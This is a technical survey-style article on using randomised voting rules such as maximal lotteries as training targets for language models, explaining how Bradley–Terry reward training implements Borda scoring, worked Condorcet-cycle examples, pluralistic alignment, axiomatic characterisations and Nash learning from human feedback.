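# Randomised social-choice rules as training targets for AI systems

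## Conflicting preference data and what reward training does with it

A randomised social-choice rule takes many people's preferences over a set of options and returns a lottery, which is a probability distribution over those options. A single draw from the lottery decides the outcome. Voting theorists have studied such rules for decades, and since 2023 machine-learning researchers have proposed several of them as training targets for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible response and samples one. A model viewed this way is called a *policy*. The proposals concern how to set these probabilities when the people whose judgements guide the training disagree about which response is better.

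Under the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, or reward training for short), developers combine all the judgements into one score per response and train the model to produce high-scoring responses. When people disagree, this amounts to a voting rule, which theorists have identified.

### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward training in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Reward training is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning (imitating good example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose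 answers a program can check. According to Lambert, reward training mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. When two people disagree about these, no automatic check can settle the disagreement.

The data are mostly pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. The shares for all pairs make up the *population preference*. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), most methods in this literature take only the population preference as input.

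Pooling comparisons loses a good deal of information about people's preferences. Suppose the first of two responses wins 60% of the comparisons. This could mean that 60% of people firmly want the first response and 40% firmly want the second, or that everybody is torn and picks the first six times out of ten. The pooled data look the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the underlying types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

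To get from shares to scores, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score $r(y)$ and that

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean an even split in choices between two responses, and a gap of about 0.41 means a 60–40 split. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that applying the model to annotators assumes that every response has a single fixed utility and that disagreement is noise, caused by random bias around that utility.

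The reward model is a neural network, often the language model itself with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimising, over all recorded comparisons in which someone preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the sum of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big).$$

They then look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

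Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The weight $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

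This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\tau \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to train the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. Their method, DPO, pursues the same objective under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it inherits whatever that assumption does to disagreement.

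### The voting rule in the Bradley–Terry fit

Fix one prompt. Suppose the developers know the population preference exactly, draw both candidates in each comparison independently from one distribution $D$ over responses, and may give every response whatever score they like. The loss to minimise is then

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y') \log \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of $y$ this condition reads

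$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The right side is the average win rate of $y$ against a randomly drawn response, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. This is the *Borda score* of $y$, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. The left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. It is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

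The identity appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament players, and Halpern and colleagues trace several independent rediscoveries. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the ranking result to RLHF. They treat the annotator's identity as *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the comparison but isn't given to the reward model as input.

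The theorem describes the ideal result of minimising the loss, which a deployed reward model may not reach. The proof needs unlimited data and a minimum at finite scores. The second condition fails if, say, everyone prefers one response to all the others, since its best-fitting score is then infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues fix this with a small penalty on large scores. A more serious idealisation is that each response's score can be chosen freely. In practice one network scores all responses to all prompts, so changing one score moves others. Halpern and colleagues recount a result by Luise Ge and co-workers for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the responses. In some populations, every annotator prefers one response to another and the fitted reward still ranks the two the wrong way round, which Borda would never do.

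An experiment in a toy setting offers some support. Siththaranjan and colleagues used alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either double that number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip, so average utility keeps rising up to 1. The Borda score halves at the threshold, from 0.9 to 0.45, because the high alternatives lose nearly every comparison when the coin flip sets their utility to zero. The learned scores followed the Borda scores closely and departed from average utility.

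The same paper also tests reward models for language models, using a public dataset in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The hidden context here is the criterion, not the person. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response to a manipulative prompt (a "jailbreak") above a safe one. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7% of prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness half for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. These results are consistent with a reward that averages over conflicting judgements, but they don't show whether that average is Borda or another kind.

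Borda scoring favours a response that most people find acceptable against most rivals over one that splits people into admirers and opponents. It ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so reward training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, while the students who depend on the grant lose a lot. Borda voting also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and annotators whose comparisons are used to fit a Bradley–Terry model have the same reason.

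### Three groups and a cycle

A small example makes the consequences easier to follow. Three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, divide a population as follows.

| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The first and third groups, 65% of people, prefer A to B. The first and second, 75%, prefer B to C, and the second and third, 60%, prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, called a *Condorcet cycle* after the Marquis de Condorcet.

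A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. The more popular response in the 60–40 split is one, but the three-group population has none, since each response loses to some other. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set by majority. It contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one, and all three responses in the three-group population. Adding a fourth response that everybody ranked last would leave the Smith set as A, B and C.

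A wins 65% of comparisons against B and 40% against C, an average of 52.5%. B wins 35% against A and 75% against C, an average of 55%. C wins 60% against A and 25% against B, an average of 42.5%. By the theorem, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, A second and C last, so a policy that only maximises the reward always returns B.

No set of scores can describe this population correctly. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A must multiply to 1, but here their product is about 8.4. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction to transitive preferences as the reason for replacing the single reward with a game between policies. With all pairs compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.134 for B, 0.067 for A and −0.202 for C, which imply the following shares.

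| Comparison | True share | Share implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit is off by 17 points on every pair. It has to match each response's average win rate, so any remaining error must be the same size on every pair and run in the same direction around the cycle. In two of the three comparisons, the fitted scores put the wrong response ahead. The reward omits the cyclic part of the disagreement, so later optimisation against that reward cannot recover it.

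B's victory also depends on which other responses are included. Without C, A beats B by 65 to 35. C is the weakest of the three on average, yet including it puts B ahead of A. Adding a paraphrase can also change the winner. Suppose a second version of B is added that people like exactly as much as the first, so they split evenly between the two. A beats each version of B with 65% and loses to C, for an average of 0.567, while each version of B averages 0.533. Reward maximisation would now return A, although nobody's opinion has changed.

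### The case for choosing the rule deliberately

Language models constantly produce near-duplicates of this kind, which rarely cause problems in elections. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) say that robustness to near-duplicates ("independence of clones") matters for chatbots, and note that Borda badly lacks it. They argue more broadly that anyone who trains a model on several people's judgements is already doing social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Developers decide whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the answers. Doing this without the theory risks repeating mistakes that others analysed long ago.

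The choice of rule can change which alternative comes first, even when the ballots are the same. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives, again with a majority cycle. Borda puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which in this example discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, puts B first.

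Theory does not settle which rule is right either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning arbitrary individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking can meet three conditions at once. The conditions are that the method respects unanimous preferences, that the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two, and that no one person's ranking always prevails. Conitzer and colleagues take the usual course of dropping the second condition, which lets other alternatives have some influence. The effect of C on the contest between A and B is therefore not enough to discredit Borda. The choice is among imperfect rules, and they object that reward training makes it implicitly. They expect a deliberate choice to bring fairer systems, better-informed feedback and wider acceptance, but their position paper offers these benefits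 as reasons for a research programme and does not measure them.

One of their suggestions is that a rule could choose among lotteries, meaning probability distributions over responses, instead of single responses. They argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. Comparing distributions is hard, but people could keep comparing single responses, and a probabilistic rule would turn those comparisons into a distribution.

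### Two sources of randomness

A reward-trained model still gives varied answers unless the penalty is negligible. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows where this variety comes from. The table applies the formula to the three-group population, using the scores from the fit above.

| Reference policy (A, B, C) | $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 1 | 35.3% | 37.7% | 27.0% |
| equal thirds | 0.1 | 33.0% | 64.7% | 2.2% |
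| equal thirds | 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.1 | 79.8% | 19.5% | 0.7% |

The four rows have the same population but differ in the penalty weight, which the developers pick, and the reference policy, which reflects the text and example answers the model learned from earlier. As $\tau$ shrinks, the mixture disappears. If the reference policy leans heavily towards A, A keeps the highest probability despite its lower score.

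The preferences do have some influence, because responses with close Borda scores get close rewards, which produce more mixing at a given $\tau$. In particular settings the outcome can even look proportional. With two responses, an even reference policy and $\tau = 1$, a 60–40 split yields probabilities of exactly 60% and 40%, the kind of result that proposals for *preference matching* are meant to guarantee. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same split yields 98% and 2%.

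The probabilities in a lottery target come from the pattern of disagreement itself, and would exist without a KL penalty or a reference policy. A maximal lottery, defined as one that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin, gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30% in the three-group population. B gets the lowest probability, although pure reward maximisation would always return it. Developers who train towards a lottery may still add a KL penalty for practical reasons, in which case the policy's randomness comes from both the disagreement and the penalty, and only the part due to disagreement reflects the preferences of the people who were asked.

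### Three senses of pluralism

Whether a lottery is a good way to serve a divided population depends on what serving it means. *Pluralistic alignment* is the aim that AI systems should serve people with different values, without reducing them to one typical person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could meet this aim.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model answers a question with the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a given perspective or set of values when asked to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, the adaptation of a model to one user's values, as a form of steerable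 pluralism. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Given the 60–40 split, the Overton-pluralistic model would set out both answers, the steerable model would give whichever one fits the values it has been told to adopt, and the distributional model would give the majority's answer in 60% of conversations.

Lotteries are closest to the third sense but differ from it. In the three-group population, matching people's first choices would mean probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, which is not the maximal lottery. A lottery alone also cannot achieve the first sense as long as each draw is a single one-sided answer, because each user sees only that answer and may never learn that there were others, even though answers vary across the population.

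Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard training reduces the third kind of pluralism. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, encourages it to produce views about as often as they occur in that text, but reward training does not. They compared models' answers, before and after alignment training, with people's answers to an international opinion survey and a personality questionnaire. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose after alignment training from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the researchers were unsure exactly which versions they had compared. The result is best read as early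 support for the hypothesis, because the tests used only multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier.

A closer match isn't always better, either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Sorensen and colleagues concede that proportional answering repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that random variation is unwelcome where a system's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. They suggest first restricting the distribution to reasonable answers. That would deal with the misconception, but someone would have to decide which answers are reasonable.

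The three senses remain in use. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in one response. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all three senses and also distinguishes whether success is defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. This choice also matters for lotteries. If more than half of the annotators in the three-group example came from the first group, A would become the Condorcet winner, and the cycle that made a lottery attractive would disappear.

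## Maximal lotteries as a voting rule

The lottery of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C for the three-group population comes from a voting rule that Germain Kreweras considered in 1965. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) arrived at the rule independently and studied it in more detail. The rule needs only the population preference, the same input as the idealised Bradley–Terry fit. It does not convert the shares into scores, so it can keep the cyclic part of a disagreement, which a single reward has to omit.

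### The margins as a game

The majority margin of a response $x$ over a response $y$ is

$$M(x,y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x).$$

In the three-group population, the margin of A over B is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. All the margins together form a matrix.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

Swapping two responses only changes the sign of the margin between them, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry.

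Lotteries have margins over each other too. Draw one response from a lottery $p$ and another, independently, from a lottery $q$. The expected margin is

$$p^\top M q = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y).$$

The margin of $p$ over $q$, written $p^\top M q$, is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response drawn from $p$, minus the chance that they prefer the one drawn from $q$. A lottery $p$ is *maximal* if $p^\top M q \ge 0$ for every lottery $q$. Checking $p$ against single responses is enough, because its margin over a mixture is an average of its margins over the responses in the mixture.

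Since every response in the three-group population loses to another, it isn't obvious that an unbeaten lottery exists. The proof that one does uses a game. Two players choose lotteries $p$ and $q$ without seeing each other's choice, and the second player pays the first $p^\top M q$. If this amount is negative, the first pays the second. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the game has a value $v$. The first player has a lottery that secures at least $v$ on average whatever the opponent does, and the second has one that concedes at most $v$ on average. The game is symmetric, so both players can secure the same average amount. They can't both secure a gain, because one's gain is the other's loss, so $v$ must be zero. A lottery that secures zero is a maximal lottery, and if both players use it, neither can do better by switching.

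A population usually has only one maximal lottery. The exceptions involve ties. If two responses split a population evenly, every mixture of them is maximal. An odd number of people with strict rankings always produces a unique lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, add that the populations with a unique lottery form an open and dense set. This means that a small enough change to such a population leaves the lottery unique, and that any population with several maximal lotteries is arbitrarily close to populations with only one.

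Computing the lottery is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. One chooses the probabilities $p(x)$ and a number $v$ to make $v$ as large as possible, subject to

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge v \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

Brandl (2018) points out in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory* that the time needed to compute a maximal lottery grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix of pairwise margins. This is fast enough for a list of candidates with known margins. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so training methods approach the equilibrium through self-play instead.

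### Solving the three-group example

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against A, the lottery gains 0.20 when it draws C and loses 0.30 when it draws B. Working out the other two opponents in the same way gives three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & 0.20\,c \ge 0.30\,b \\
\text{against B:}\quad & 0.30\,a \ge 0.50\,c \\
\text{against C:}\quad & 0.50\,b \ge 0.20\,a
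\end{aligned}
$$

The condition against A means $c$ is at least $1.5b$. Combined with the condition against B, this makes $a$ at least $2.5b$. But the condition against C makes $a$ at most $2.5b$. So $a = 2.5b$ and $c = 1.5b$, and since the probabilities add up to one, $b = 0.2$. The lottery is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, and no other lottery meets all three conditions.

The lottery's expected margin is $0.3 \times 0.20 - 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0$ against A, $0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0$ against B, and $0.2 \times 0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0$ against C, so it ties with every response in expectation. Its advantage is in the worst case, since a policy that always returns B, as pure reward maximisation would, loses to A by 0.30.

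In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and B's margin over C is the largest, then A gets the highest probability. This is because C loses heavily to B, and a high probability of A, which beats B, offsets that loss.

Kreweras's original version used only the sign of each margin, so a narrow majority counted as much as a landslide. That version would give A, B and C a probability of one third each. Fishburn's formulation also allows the size of the margins to count, and Halpern and colleagues use that form in their survey of AI alignment. In the 60–40 split, both versions give the majority's response, which has a margin of 0.20, a probability of 100%.

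Several fields have rediscovered the rule. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen proposed it in 2010 as the "game theory method" of voting and thought it simple enough for practical use. In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and co-workers introduced the "von Neumann winner" for dueling bandits, learning problems in which a system repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, equate the von Neumann winner with the maximal lottery and use a regularised version of it to select sets of winning AI systems for particular prompts or user groups.

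### Adding responses and adding people

A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it gives a Condorcet winner 100% probability whenever there is one. Maximal lotteries have this property because any lottery that puts some probability elsewhere loses to the Condorcet winner. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so the winner gets 100% whether the split is 51–49 or 99–1. Brandl and colleagues also point out that the rule has to randomise only when every response loses to another, which with strict majorities means only when there is a cycle.

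In voting theory, two responses are *exact clones* if everybody ranks them next to each other, even if people prefer one to the other. *Independence of clones* requires that adding a clone of a response leave the probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Adding the second, equally liked version of B made A overtake B under Borda. Under the maximal lottery, A stays at 50% and C at 30%, and the two versions of B share the remaining 20% in any proportion.

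*Composition consistency* also determines how clones divide their share. Each clone gets the share it would receive if the rule were applied to the clones alone, multiplied by the share of the whole cluster. If 60% of people prefer the second version of B to the first, the second wins outright and takes all of B's 20%. If B had three versions in a perfectly even cycle, each would get a third of the 20%.

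*Population consistency* matters when developers merge two groups of annotators. It requires that if each group separately chooses the same lottery, the merged group also chooses it. Suppose annotators in one country have the three-group margins of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and annotators in another have margins half as large, at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10. Both countries produce the lottery of 50%, 20% and 30%. Pooling equal numbers of people gives margins of 0.225, 0.375 and 0.15, which produce the same lottery. The property always holds because the pooled margins are weighted averages of the separate ones, so if no alternative beats a lottery in either group, none beats it in the pooled group. The property doesn't apply to groups that choose different lotteries.

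Maximal lotteries satisfy *participation*, which means that no voter does worse by voting than by abstaining. Violations of participation are called the no-show paradox, and they affect rules in actual use. Brandt's slides *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* reproduce a comparison by the political scientist Dan Felsenthal in which the paradox affects both instant runoff and the Schulze method, which the Debian software project uses.

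In this result, "worse" is defined by *pairwise comparison*, under which a person prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to give them the response they like better. Brandl shows that participation is then compatible with Condorcet consistency, although the two conflict in general. To prove participation for maximal lotteries, let $M$ be the margins without the newcomers, counted in people, and $N$ the margins among the newcomers alone. Let $p$ be the lottery without them and $p'$ the lottery with them. Since $p$ is maximal for $M$, $p'^\top M p \le 0$. Since $p'$ is maximal for $M + N$, $p'^\top (M+N)\, p \ge 0$. Subtracting gives $p'^\top N p \ge 0$, so newcomers who share a ranking like the new lottery at least as much as the old one.

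Whether voting can leave someone worse off depends on how lotteries are compared. Suppose the three-group population has 100 members, and ten more people join who rank A first, B second and C last. The margins, in people, become 40 for A over B, 60 for B over C and 10 for C over A. The new lottery is 54.5% A, 9.1% B and 36.4% C, so C has become more likely even though the newcomers all rank it last. By pairwise comparison the newcomers break even, since a draw from the new lottery is better for them than a draw from the old one 30% of the time and worse 30% of the time. But a newcomer who values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0 sees their expected value fall from 0.68 to about 0.63, and would have done better by abstaining. Even by pairwise comparison, participation rules out only gains from abstaining, not gains from misreporting one's preferences.

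### Two conditions that single out the rule

Many rules satisfy at least one of these properties. The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues is that only the rule that returns the maximal lotteries satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency.

The theorem assumes some background conditions. The rule treats all people alike and depends only on the share of people with each ranking. When there are two responses and everyone prefers the same one, the rule returns that response. If it accepts two lotteries, it accepts every mixture of them. It is continuous in the sense that if a sequence of populations and the lotteries chosen for them both converge, the rule accepts the limiting lottery for the limiting population. It accepts several lotteries only for exceptional populations.

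Under these conditions, no deterministic rule can satisfy both population and composition consistency. Brandl and colleagues connect this to the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population consistency is the characteristic property of Borda's rule and other rules that score each position in a ranking, but these rules handle clones badly. Several rules in Condorcet's tradition handle clones well, but no deterministic rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is population-consistent. Randomising when there is no Condorcet winner removes the conflict.

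Both conditions are necessary. Cubing every margin before solving the game gives a different lottery for the three groups, about 78% A, 5% B and 17% C. This variant is composition-consistent but violates population consistency with four or more alternatives. Random dictatorship, which draws one person and returns their favourite, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent.

A second version of the theorem, perhaps more useful for deciding between lotteries, replaces composition consistency with independence of clones and Condorcet consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies every condition in this version except Condorcet consistency. Maximal lotteries and random dictatorship therefore both handle merged groups and clones properly, and the choice between them depends on whether a bare majority should always get its way. In the 60–40 split, random dictatorship chooses the minority's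 response 40% of the time.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, keep the main conclusion but prove it for finite groups of individual people, where the original dealt in fractions of a population. That is the standard setting in social choice theory and makes the theorem easier to compare with others. It also requires some changes to the background conditions:

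- Continuity is weaker. If adding some fixed group to any number of copies of a population always produces one particular lottery, the original population must accept that lottery too.
- When one person chooses between two responses, the rule must merely avoid returning the less preferred one with certainty.
- Whenever the rule accepts several lotteries, there must be one additional person whose arrival would leave a single lottery. Maximal lotteries do better than this. Ties between them occur only in even-sized groups, so any additional person breaks the tie.
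- Copying the whole population must not change the outcome, which held automatically when the rule saw only fractions.
- Probabilities may be any real numbers, whereas the original proof allowed only fractions of whole numbers.

The 2026 paper also examines which of the theorem's assumptions are necessary. Without the tie-breaking condition, a rule that accepts every lottery would qualify. Without the condition on a single person, a rule that reverses everybody's ranking and then finds a maximal lottery would also qualify. Whether the condition on copied populations is necessary remains open. The supply of alternatives has to be infinite, because with any finite supply of at least four, other rules satisfy both conditions. These rules can omit some maximal lotteries or, with at least five alternatives, add lotteries that are not maximal, but every lottery they return is still approximately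 maximal. Assuming an infinite supply is reasonable for written responses, since infinitely many texts are possible if length is unlimited, though any deployed system has a length limit.

A related theorem in Brandl and Brandt (2024), *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, uses similar conditions on merging games and duplicating actions to single out equilibrium play. The theorem about maximal lotteries concerns people's rankings and applies to a narrower class of games, so it does not follow from this one.

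### Arrow's conditions and preferences over lotteries

Arrow's three conditions (unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the absence of a dictator) cannot all hold for a collective ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, found a setting in which they can all hold, and in which exactly one rule satisfies them if all people must also count equally. Unlike in Arrow's setting, the collective preference is over lotteries and need not be transitive, so it can contain cycles.

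Without transitivity, some choices would normally have no best option. With lotteries, two milder conditions are enough to guarantee a best lottery over any given list of responses. *Continuity* means that a slight change to a lottery does not overturn a strict preference. *Convexity* means that mixing preserves preferences, so a lottery that is better than each of two others is also better than any mixture of them. The theorem also uses a technical symmetry condition.

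The result depends on how people compare lotteries. Brandl and Brandt assume pairwise comparison, which participation also relies on. Under this assumption, someone who ranks A above B above C would prefer a lottery of two-thirds A and one-third C to getting B for certain, and would be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. This holds whether they find B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C.

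People with perfectly consistent rankings can have cyclic preferences over lotteries under this assumption. Take someone who ranks five responses from first to fifth, and three lotteries:

- X always gives their third choice.
- Y gives their second choice with probability 0.6 and their fifth with probability 0.4.
- Z gives their first choice with probability 0.4 and their fourth with probability 0.6.

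Y gives a better response than X 60% of the time, and X gives a better one than Z 60% of the time. Z gives a better response than Y 64% of the time, because it wins whenever it yields the first choice, and also when it yields the fourth choice and Y yields the fifth. The person prefers Y to X, X to Z, and Z to Y.

*Unanimity* means that lottery $p$ ranks above lottery $q$ collectively if at least one person prefers $p$ to $q$ and nobody prefers $q$ to $p$. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that collective preferences among the lotteries over any subset of the responses depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries. Only one rule that treats everybody equally satisfies both conditions. It ranks $p$ above $q$ exactly when $p^\top M q > 0$, and the best lotteries under this ranking are the maximal lotteries.

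Even with independence in this sense, removing a response can change the proportions between the other probabilities. With C on the list, A gets 50% and B gets 20%, but without C, A gets 100%. The collective comparison between A and B stays the same in both cases, at a margin of 0.30. Removing a response that has zero probability does not change the lottery. For example, if a fourth response that everybody ranks last joins the three-group list, it gets zero probability and the lottery remains 50%, 20% and 30%.

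Avoiding the impossibility also depends on requiring independence only for sets consisting of all the lotteries over some subset of responses. The impossibility would return if the condition had to hold for every convex set of lotteries.

Most economists instead assume that each person assigns a utility to every outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that if both individual and collective preferences take this form, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment are compatible only when each person divides the alternatives into at most two classes, say acceptable and unacceptable. With at least four alternatives, the rule is then approval voting.

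They also give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. One person assigns utilities of 1, 0 and 0 to three alternatives, and another assigns 1/3, 1 and 0. Adding the utilities puts the first alternative ahead of the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second alternative rises from 0 to 1/2, the second alternative leads by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank the two as before.

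Maximal lotteries come from the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions, if one also requires equal treatment and assumes that people compare lotteries pairwise. Brandl and Brandt prove that no larger set of individual preferences would allow such a rule, given some requirements on how varied the preferences must be. The AI literature sometimes states the result more briefly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to the comparison of AI agents, states that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and mentions that condition's role in Arrow's theorem. The result does not cover people who weigh outcomes by how much they like them.

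Brandl and Brandt cite experimental evidence in favour of pairwise comparison, and experiments have repeatedly found that people violate expected-utility theory. How much this restriction matters depends on the question. The assumption seems harmless for a choice between two writing styles. It looks much less plausible if C is dangerous medical advice, because hardly anyone in the first group would then be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C.

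Brandl and colleagues suggest that lotteries suit frequent decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch, because a risk-averse person may want a sure outcome when there will be only one draw. A chatbot's developer in effect draws millions of times, while a user with one urgent question gets a single draw.

### Near-duplicates in generated text

Exact clones are rare in practice. When people rank two paraphrases and a third answer, at least a few will place the third answer between the paraphrases, which makes the paraphrases only *approximate clones*. Independence of clones does not cover this case. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an approximate clone can shift the maximal lottery no matter how close the approximation is.

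A near-tie shows how this can happen. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the maximal lottery always returns A. The model then generates B′, a paraphrase of B with a slightly better opening sentence. Now 50.1% prefer B′ to A, and 51% prefer B′ to B. B′ is the Condorcet winner, so all the probability moves from A to B′, even though support against A is only 0.2 percentage points higher for B′ than for B. Using a closer paraphrase would not remove the problem in general, because the same thing can still happen if the population is split evenly enough.

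Away from ties, the effect can be small. Suppose that in the three-group population B′ does one percentage point better than B against both A and C, and that people are evenly split between B and B′. The lottery changes from 50% A, 20% B and 30% C to 52% A, 20% B′ and 28% C. B's entire 20% moves to its paraphrase, but a user would hardly notice because the two texts convey the same answer.

This is a practical concern with language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, sampled responses tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles, and the number of variants in each cluster depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. The maximal lottery removes one source of distortion, since the number of exact clones doesn't affect the other responses. But in a closely divided dispute,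 the side with more paraphrases on the list still has more chances to produce one that comes out slightly ahead.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and co-workers proposed for reward models. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region get small weights, so adding another paraphrase there barely changes the fitted scores. The proof assumes that similar responses get similar preference shares, and it applies to scores, not to lotteries. The method also requires a measure of distance between texts, so developers have to decide beforehand which differences in wording are too small to matter.

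## Nash learning from human feedback

The linear program for a maximal lottery needs a table of the margins between all pairs of responses, which nobody can collect for a language model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table with a model trained to predict people's preference between any two texts, and replaces the linear program with gradually training a policy to compete against another policy. The method, abbreviated NLHF, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

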